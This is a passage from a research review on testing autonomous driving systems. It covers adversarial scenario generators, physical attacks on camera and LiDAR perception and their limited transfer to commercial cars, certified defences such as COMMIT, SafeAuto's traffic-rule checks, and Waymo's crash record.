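An adversarial search may find a crash by making another car do something no driver would do. To limit this, Xu, Petiushko and colleagues (2025), in *DiffScene*, used a diffusion model, a type of generator that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by removing the noise in small steps. Here each example is a trajectory *τ*, a record of a vehicle's positions and actions over time. DiffScene pushes the trajectory towards danger at every step *k*:

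$$p(\tau^{k-1}\mid\tau^{k})\sim\mathcal N(\mu+\Sigma g,\;\Sigma),\qquad g=\nabla\big(\lambda_s J_{\text{safe}}+\lambda_f J_{\text{fun}}+\lambda_c J_{\text{con}}\big)$$

Without *g*, the model would move to *μ*, its estimate of a slightly cleaner trajectory, with random variation set by *Σ*. The gradient *g* shifts that estimate towards three goals. *J*<sub>safe</sub> rewards getting close to the ego vehicle and hitting it, *J*<sub>fun</sub> rewards keeping it from finishing its route, and *J*<sub>con</sub> rewards driving at a normal speed. The weights *λ* set how much each goal counts.

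The team compared DiffScene with six other generators in three of SafeBench's situations, using the SAC, PPO and TD3 drivers:

| Situation | Collision rate, DiffScene | Collision rate, best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Junction without traffic lights | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Other vehicle runs a red light | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Right turn | 0.79 | 0.68 |

DiffScene's paths were also the closest to ordinary ones on all three similarity measures. On the two acceleration measures, DiffScene was best in five of six comparisons. Steering the generator more strongly towards danger caused more crashes but made the paths less natural, so the user has to balance the two.

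"Natural" here means similar to how reinforcement-learning drivers behave in simulation. The diffusion model learned from 6,995 trajectories that such drivers had produced in the CARLA simulator, and the team measured similarity against a soft actor-critic (SAC) driver. Neither the training data nor the similarity measurement included recordings of people driving.

Fine-tuning a SAC driver on DiffScene's scenarios cut its collision rate at the junction without traffic lights from 0.90 to 0.26. Fine-tuning on scenarios from Learning-to-collide, the next best method, cut it to 0.32. The collision average includes only results in which the car completed more than 70% of its route, a safeguard similar to ChatScene's. Most of the fine-tuned drivers had no collisions in ordinary traffic.

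### Newer generators

Some later researchers have tried to combine a language model's flexibility with a diffusion model's realism. In *LD-Scene*, Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn a user's request into the formula that steers the diffusion model, replacing the handwritten goals of DiffScene. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AnchorDrive* that ChatScene's trajectories still differ considerably from real ones. AnchorDrive uses a language model to drive the vehicles into the requested crash, then a diffusion model to smooth out their movements. On recorded motorway traffic, 86% of AnchorDrive's scenarios ended in the intended collision, against 69% for the team's own version of LD-Scene, although LD-Scene's speeds and accelerations were closer to the real data. Because AnchorDrive also controls the ego vehicle, the 86% measures how reliably it can stage a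 crash and is not comparable with SafeBench's collision rates.

Other teams still test their methods on SafeBench. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached a collision rate of 0.893, compared with ChatScene's published 0.831. It looked for crashes that a car could physically have avoided, based on vehicles' braking distances and room to swerve. By this standard, ChatScene had a larger share of moments in which no braking or steering could have prevented the crash. Such cases reveal little about a driver's skill, so a higher collision rate does not necessarily mean a better test.

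SafeBench's published results cover only reinforcement-learning drivers. Xu and colleagues name Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and Baidu's Apollo as candidates for future tests. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also tests its generator on reinforcement-learning drivers.

Ruan and colleagues provide one of the few direct comparisons between reinforcement-learning drivers and other designs. They generated 100 left-turn scenarios against CARLA's autopilot and replayed them with seven drivers. Among the reinforcement-learning drivers, PPO crashed in 88% of the scenarios, SAC in 79% and TD3 in 57%. A rule-based driver also crashed often, in 77%. TransFuser, which drives from raw camera and LiDAR data, crashed in 16%, and the autopilot itself in 11%. PPO was the safest of SafeBench's four main drivers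 but the worst of the seven here. The comparison covers only one of eight traffic situations, but it suggests that neither the high collision rates nor the ranking on SafeBench would hold for other kinds of driving system.

Several teams have since tested more capable driving systems. *SaFeR* (2026) tested its scenarios on a planner that uses a diffusion model to choose the car's path. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) tested end-to-end systems, in which one network goes from sensor data to a planned path. They attacked a small copy of each system's planning stage to avoid rendering video at every step of the search for dangerous scenes. They found that 95.9% of the collisions of one system, DiffusionDrive, were planning failures in which it had reliably detected the other road users. Fine-tuning on the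 resulting scenes cut DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 37.5% to 19.2%, and that of another system, SparseDrive, from 28.0% to 12.2%.

Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, turned recordings of ordinary drives into photorealistic dangerous scenes and cut SparseDrive's collision rate from 52.7% to 28.2%. Both teams used the NeuroNCAP benchmark, but their starting figures for SparseDrive differ too much for the two improvements to be compared directly. Theocharous and colleagues also found that the benefit varied between the two systems they trained, and that better path prediction on recorded data did not always bring an equal gain in safety when the system steered the car.

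## How far do these results carry over to cars on the road?

These results carry over only in part. A few attacks that fool detectors have also worked on cars sold to the public, but most fail against a car's complete software. No one seems to have publicly shown a shaped object making a commercial self-driving car crash. SafeBench's traffic scenarios have not been similarly tested on real cars, although they can now be compared with the long record of ordinary driving by Waymo's driverless taxis.

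### Does a missed object lead to a crash?

Most attack papers don't cover whether their results carry over to cars on the road. In *PASS* (2022), Hu, Shen and colleagues looked at 23 attacks on the camera software that detects objects and traffic lights, and found that 20 had been tested only on that software. One of the 20 was the stop-sign attack by Eykholt, Li and their co-authors. The exceptions they cite include MSF-ADV, which was tested in a simulation that ended in a crash.

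One reason these results may not carry over to the road is tracking software, which follows each object from one camera frame to the next and keeps it on the car's list through short gaps. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) reports that Apollo starts tracking an object after four detections in a row and drops it only after six misses in a row. If an attack hides an object in 60% of frames, and each frame is independent, the chance that it hides the object in six given frames in a row is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. Real misses cluster, so the true figure would be higher, but still well below 60%. In a competition that Hu and colleagues ran, a patch with a success rate above 60% failed to make a simulated car hit a truck, because the software kept tracking the truck.

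Wang and colleagues tested whether stop-sign attacks could get past this. They printed signs with patches from three published attacks, including one by Eykholt, Li and their co-authors, and filmed them from the road at distances from 45 to 4 metres. They ran the footage through four detectors to measure how often each missed the sign at each distance. A simulated car using Apollo's planner then approached a stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour, and the simulator hid the sign from it at the measured rates.

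The attacks had an average success rate of about 45% against the detectors, and the best reached 71%, but the car never ran the stop sign. The attacks worked mainly at long range, before the car needed to react. At 30 miles an hour, the car needed about 15 metres to brake, and one detector still found an altered sign in 90% of frames at 15 to 20 metres.

A later test in the same paper shows that that zero depends on the car's settings. With gentler braking at 35 miles an hour, one of the same attacks made the car run the sign in 20% of trials with Apollo's tracking settings and 50% with Autoware.AI's.

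How far the results carry over also depends on how the attacker designs the patch. A sign of width *L* at distance *D* appears *s* = *fL*/*D* wide to a camera with focal length *f*. As a car approaches at a steady speed, the sign therefore appears small for much longer than it appears large, with the time at each size proportional to 1/*s*². Earlier attackers gave all sizes equal weight when training their patches. Wang and colleagues used the realistic weighting and concentrated on the distances at which failing to detect the sign affects braking. The share of trials in which the car ran the sign rose by about 70 percentage points on average.

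An existing attack on pedestrian detection needed no such redesign. It uses a patterned T-shirt to hide the wearer from a camera. In simulation, the car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average, with rates from 0% to 100% depending on the detector and the speed.

None of these tests involved LiDAR or a shaped object, but a shaped object would also have to evade a tracker. MSF-ADV's cone did so in simulation, where both detectors missed it in every frame. In the MSF-ADV road test, Apollo's LiDAR network detected the altered cube in one frame out of 108, which would not start a track if the tracker required four detections in a row. Wang and colleagues' study is not a fully independent check on MSF-ADV, because Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen co-wrote both papers.

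### Tests on commercial cars

Wang and Chen's group then tested the sign attacks on real cars. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), the team borrowed or rented four car models from some of the best-selling brands in the United States. The cars read road signs with a camera and display them to the driver. The team did not know how the cars' software worked, so they designed patches to fool two public detectors and tested whether the patches also fooled the cars.

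Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, which gave the team five targets. The team designed each of three attacks on two detectors, then tested all 30 combinations of attack, detector and target three times each. The attack never worked in 28 of them. In the other two it worked every time, hiding the stop sign from the same car model. One of those two used the method from Eykholt, Li and their co-authors. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar detectors.

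The team thinks one major reason is that the cars keep detected signs in memory. They showed each parked car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. If there were ten such moments and the attack had an independent 90% chance at each, it would succeed only 35% of the time. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a fake sign, because one false detection is enough. With an independent 10% chance at each of the ten moments, that attack would succeed 65% of the time.

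The team drove at 5 miles an hour on a rooftop car park in good light, and judged success by what the car displayed, not by how it drove. The attacks were flat patches aimed at cameras. The tests therefore don't show whether the same cars would miss a cone shaped to evade detection, or whether they store the positions of obstacles for as long as those of signs. There is less reason to store obstacles that long, since cones are more likely to move than stop signs.

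### Later attacks on LiDAR and fusion

The 2024 attack by Zhu and colleagues, which targets LiDAR, camera and radar together, is closer to Li's fusion work. In a test on a real vehicle, two small objects were enough to hide another vehicle continuously, which matters because a tracker can bridge short gaps in detection. The result concerns the test vehicle's perception and does not establish that the vehicle would have crashed.

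Cheng and colleagues re-examined object attacks on LiDAR detectors in 2025 and found that attacks designed in simulation could also work on a physical LiDAR sensor. They attribute the difficulty of reproducing earlier results to differences in set-up and hardware. An attack's success also depends on the type of fusion. Cui and colleagues' version of MSF-ADV usually fooled one learned fusion detector and almost never fooled the other, so neither result reliably predicts how well the attack would work on a company's own detector.

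### COMMIT: a guarantee against small movements

Cao and colleagues found no certified defence that suited their attack. *COMMIT* (Huang, Linyi Li and colleagues, 2024, with Bo Li as last author) introduced the first certified defence for camera and LiDAR fusion, though it covers a different kind of change. It guarantees that a detector will still find the car ahead if that car turns by up to a set angle, or if its distance varies within a set range.

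The method adds random noise to the image and the point cloud many times, runs the detector on each noisy copy, and takes the median of the results. A small change in the input can shift this median only by a limited amount. The team tests a grid of angles *α*<sub>i</sub> and uses that limit to cover every angle *z* in between:

$$h_{0.5}(z)\;\ge\;\min_i h_{q}(\alpha_i),\qquad q=\Phi(-r),\qquad r^2=\Big(\frac{M_x}{\sigma_x}\Big)^2+\Big(\frac{M_p}{\sigma_p}\Big)^2$$

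Here *h*<sub>0.5</sub> is the detector's median confidence under noise, and its confidence is below *h*<sub>q</sub> in a fraction *q* of the noisy copies. *M*<sub>x</sub> and *M*<sub>p</sub> measure how far the image and the point cloud can be from those at the nearest tested angle. The noise levels are *σ*<sub>x</sub> and *σ*<sub>p</sub>, and *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution. *r* combines the two distances, each relative to its noise level. When *r* is 1, *q* is about 0.16, so if the noisy detector's confidence is above 0.8 at least 84% of the time at every tested angle, its median confidence is above 0.8 at all the angles in between.

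The team applied COMMIT to four detectors in 62 CARLA scenes for each type of movement. The table gives the share of scenes in which COMMIT could guarantee the result. "Found" means a confidence above 0.8, and "located" means the predicted box overlaps the true one by more than half.

| Detector | Sensors | Found, turned up to 30° | Located, turned up to 30° | Found, 10–15 m away | Located, 10–15 m away |
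|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A zero means there is no guarantee, but the detector may still work. SECOND, for instance, located the car in 81% of scenes at the worst distance the team tried. The results only partly support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that fusion models are more robust than single-sensor ones. CLOCs is the only detector with a guarantee in every column, but FocalsConv, also a fusion model, has none for distance. For turns of up to 20 degrees, SECOND, which uses only LiDAR, did better on location than either fusion model. It had a guarantee in all the scenes, against 69% for CLOCs.

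The guarantees hold with 95% confidence and apply only to the version of the detector that averages over noise. They also assume that within a tiny range of angles or distances, the sensor data differ most between the two ends of the range. The team checked this assumption on examples but could not prove it.

COMMIT does not certify against a reshaped cone. A grid of test values can cover a rotation, which has one parameter. But a mesh with 100 movable vertices has 300 parameters, and testing just two values of each would take 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

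### SafeAuto: checking a driver against traffic rules

*SafeAuto* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a project with the self-driving company Nuro, deals with a later stage, choosing what to do. It starts with a language model that takes in camera images and proposes actions such as "slow down". Zhang, Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o to turn California's driver handbook into logical rules, and the system learns a weight for each rule from data. The probability of an action rises exponentially with the total weight of the rules it satisfies.

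Suppose that in SafeAuto the rule "at a stop sign, stop or slow down" has weight 3, and the rule "do what the language model proposes" has weight 1. If the model proposes accelerating at a stop sign, stopping is *e*² (about seven) times as probable as accelerating. SafeAuto then prompts the model again with an instruction to stop the car.

On recorded drives from the BDD-X dataset, this check cut the share of proposed actions that broke a traffic rule from 5.90% to 4.50%. On the DriveLM dataset, the share fell from 1.03% to 0.75%, a difference of only about two actions in a test set of 685 conversations. Most of the improvement on BDD-X came earlier, when changes to the model's training and the retrieval of similar past drives lowered the rate from 11.64% to 5.90%.

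SafeAuto offers no proof of safety. Its rules are weighted, so other rules can outweigh any one of them, and the stop-sign rule applies only if a camera detector has found the sign. In the example above, if a sticker hid the sign from the detector, no rule would count against the language model's proposal. The team also tested SafeAuto only on recorded data, where its choices could not change what happened next.

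### Testing before deployment

Li's papers treat simulation as a step before road tests. Xu and colleagues call for track tests before deployment, and Huang and colleagues also place certification before deployment, partly because certification is slow. Few academic groups can run track tests. Hu and colleagues put the price of a fully equipped self-driving car at about $250,000, not including the cost of a track. Simulation is cheaper, safer and easier to repeat, but its results depend on how accurately it models sensors and physics.

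Li does not seem to have commented publicly on how companies should test driving systems, or on applying these methods to other kinds of AI. Her views on validation have to come from the papers.

### What Waymo's mileage shows

Xu and colleagues justified SafeBench partly by saying that conventional testing needs hundreds of millions of miles. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says it has now driven that far, covering more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 841 fewer, which implies about 185 instead of about 1,025. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries, or 55 fewer, which implies about three instead of 58.

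At Xu and colleagues' rate of one safety-critical situation per 30,000 miles, 270 million miles would include about 9,000 of them. That is enough to compare the cars with human drivers, at least for the more common kinds of crash. But Waymo drove these miles on public roads, after judging the cars ready to drive without anyone at the wheel. Developers can't wait for such a record to find out whether new software is safe to release, so they still have reason to use simulation.

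Outside analysts have found a similar pattern, with some exceptions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's cars from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

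On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones and that one had tried to pass a police traffic break. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all five areas where it had been available, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

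The ban and the crash record are compatible. An earlier edition of Waymo's comparison, with data through December 2025, used human crash rates for surface streets, so its results provide little evidence about freeways. A car can also repeat a mistake in one unusual situation without much effect on a crash total over millions of ordinary miles. Scenario testing is meant to find such mistakes, but it covers only the situations its designers include, and none of the eight in SafeBench is a construction zone.

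Mileage is even weaker evidence about deliberate attacks. If a type of crash never happens in *n* miles, its rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence, or one per 90 million miles when *n* is 270 million. This assumes that future driving will resemble past driving, but an attacker can break that assumption by choosing the road and preparing an object for it. If nobody placed an adversarial object in front of a Waymo car during those miles, the record includes no such attacks, and more miles of the same kind wouldn't add any. Testing whether the cars are vulnerable would require putting such objects in front of them.
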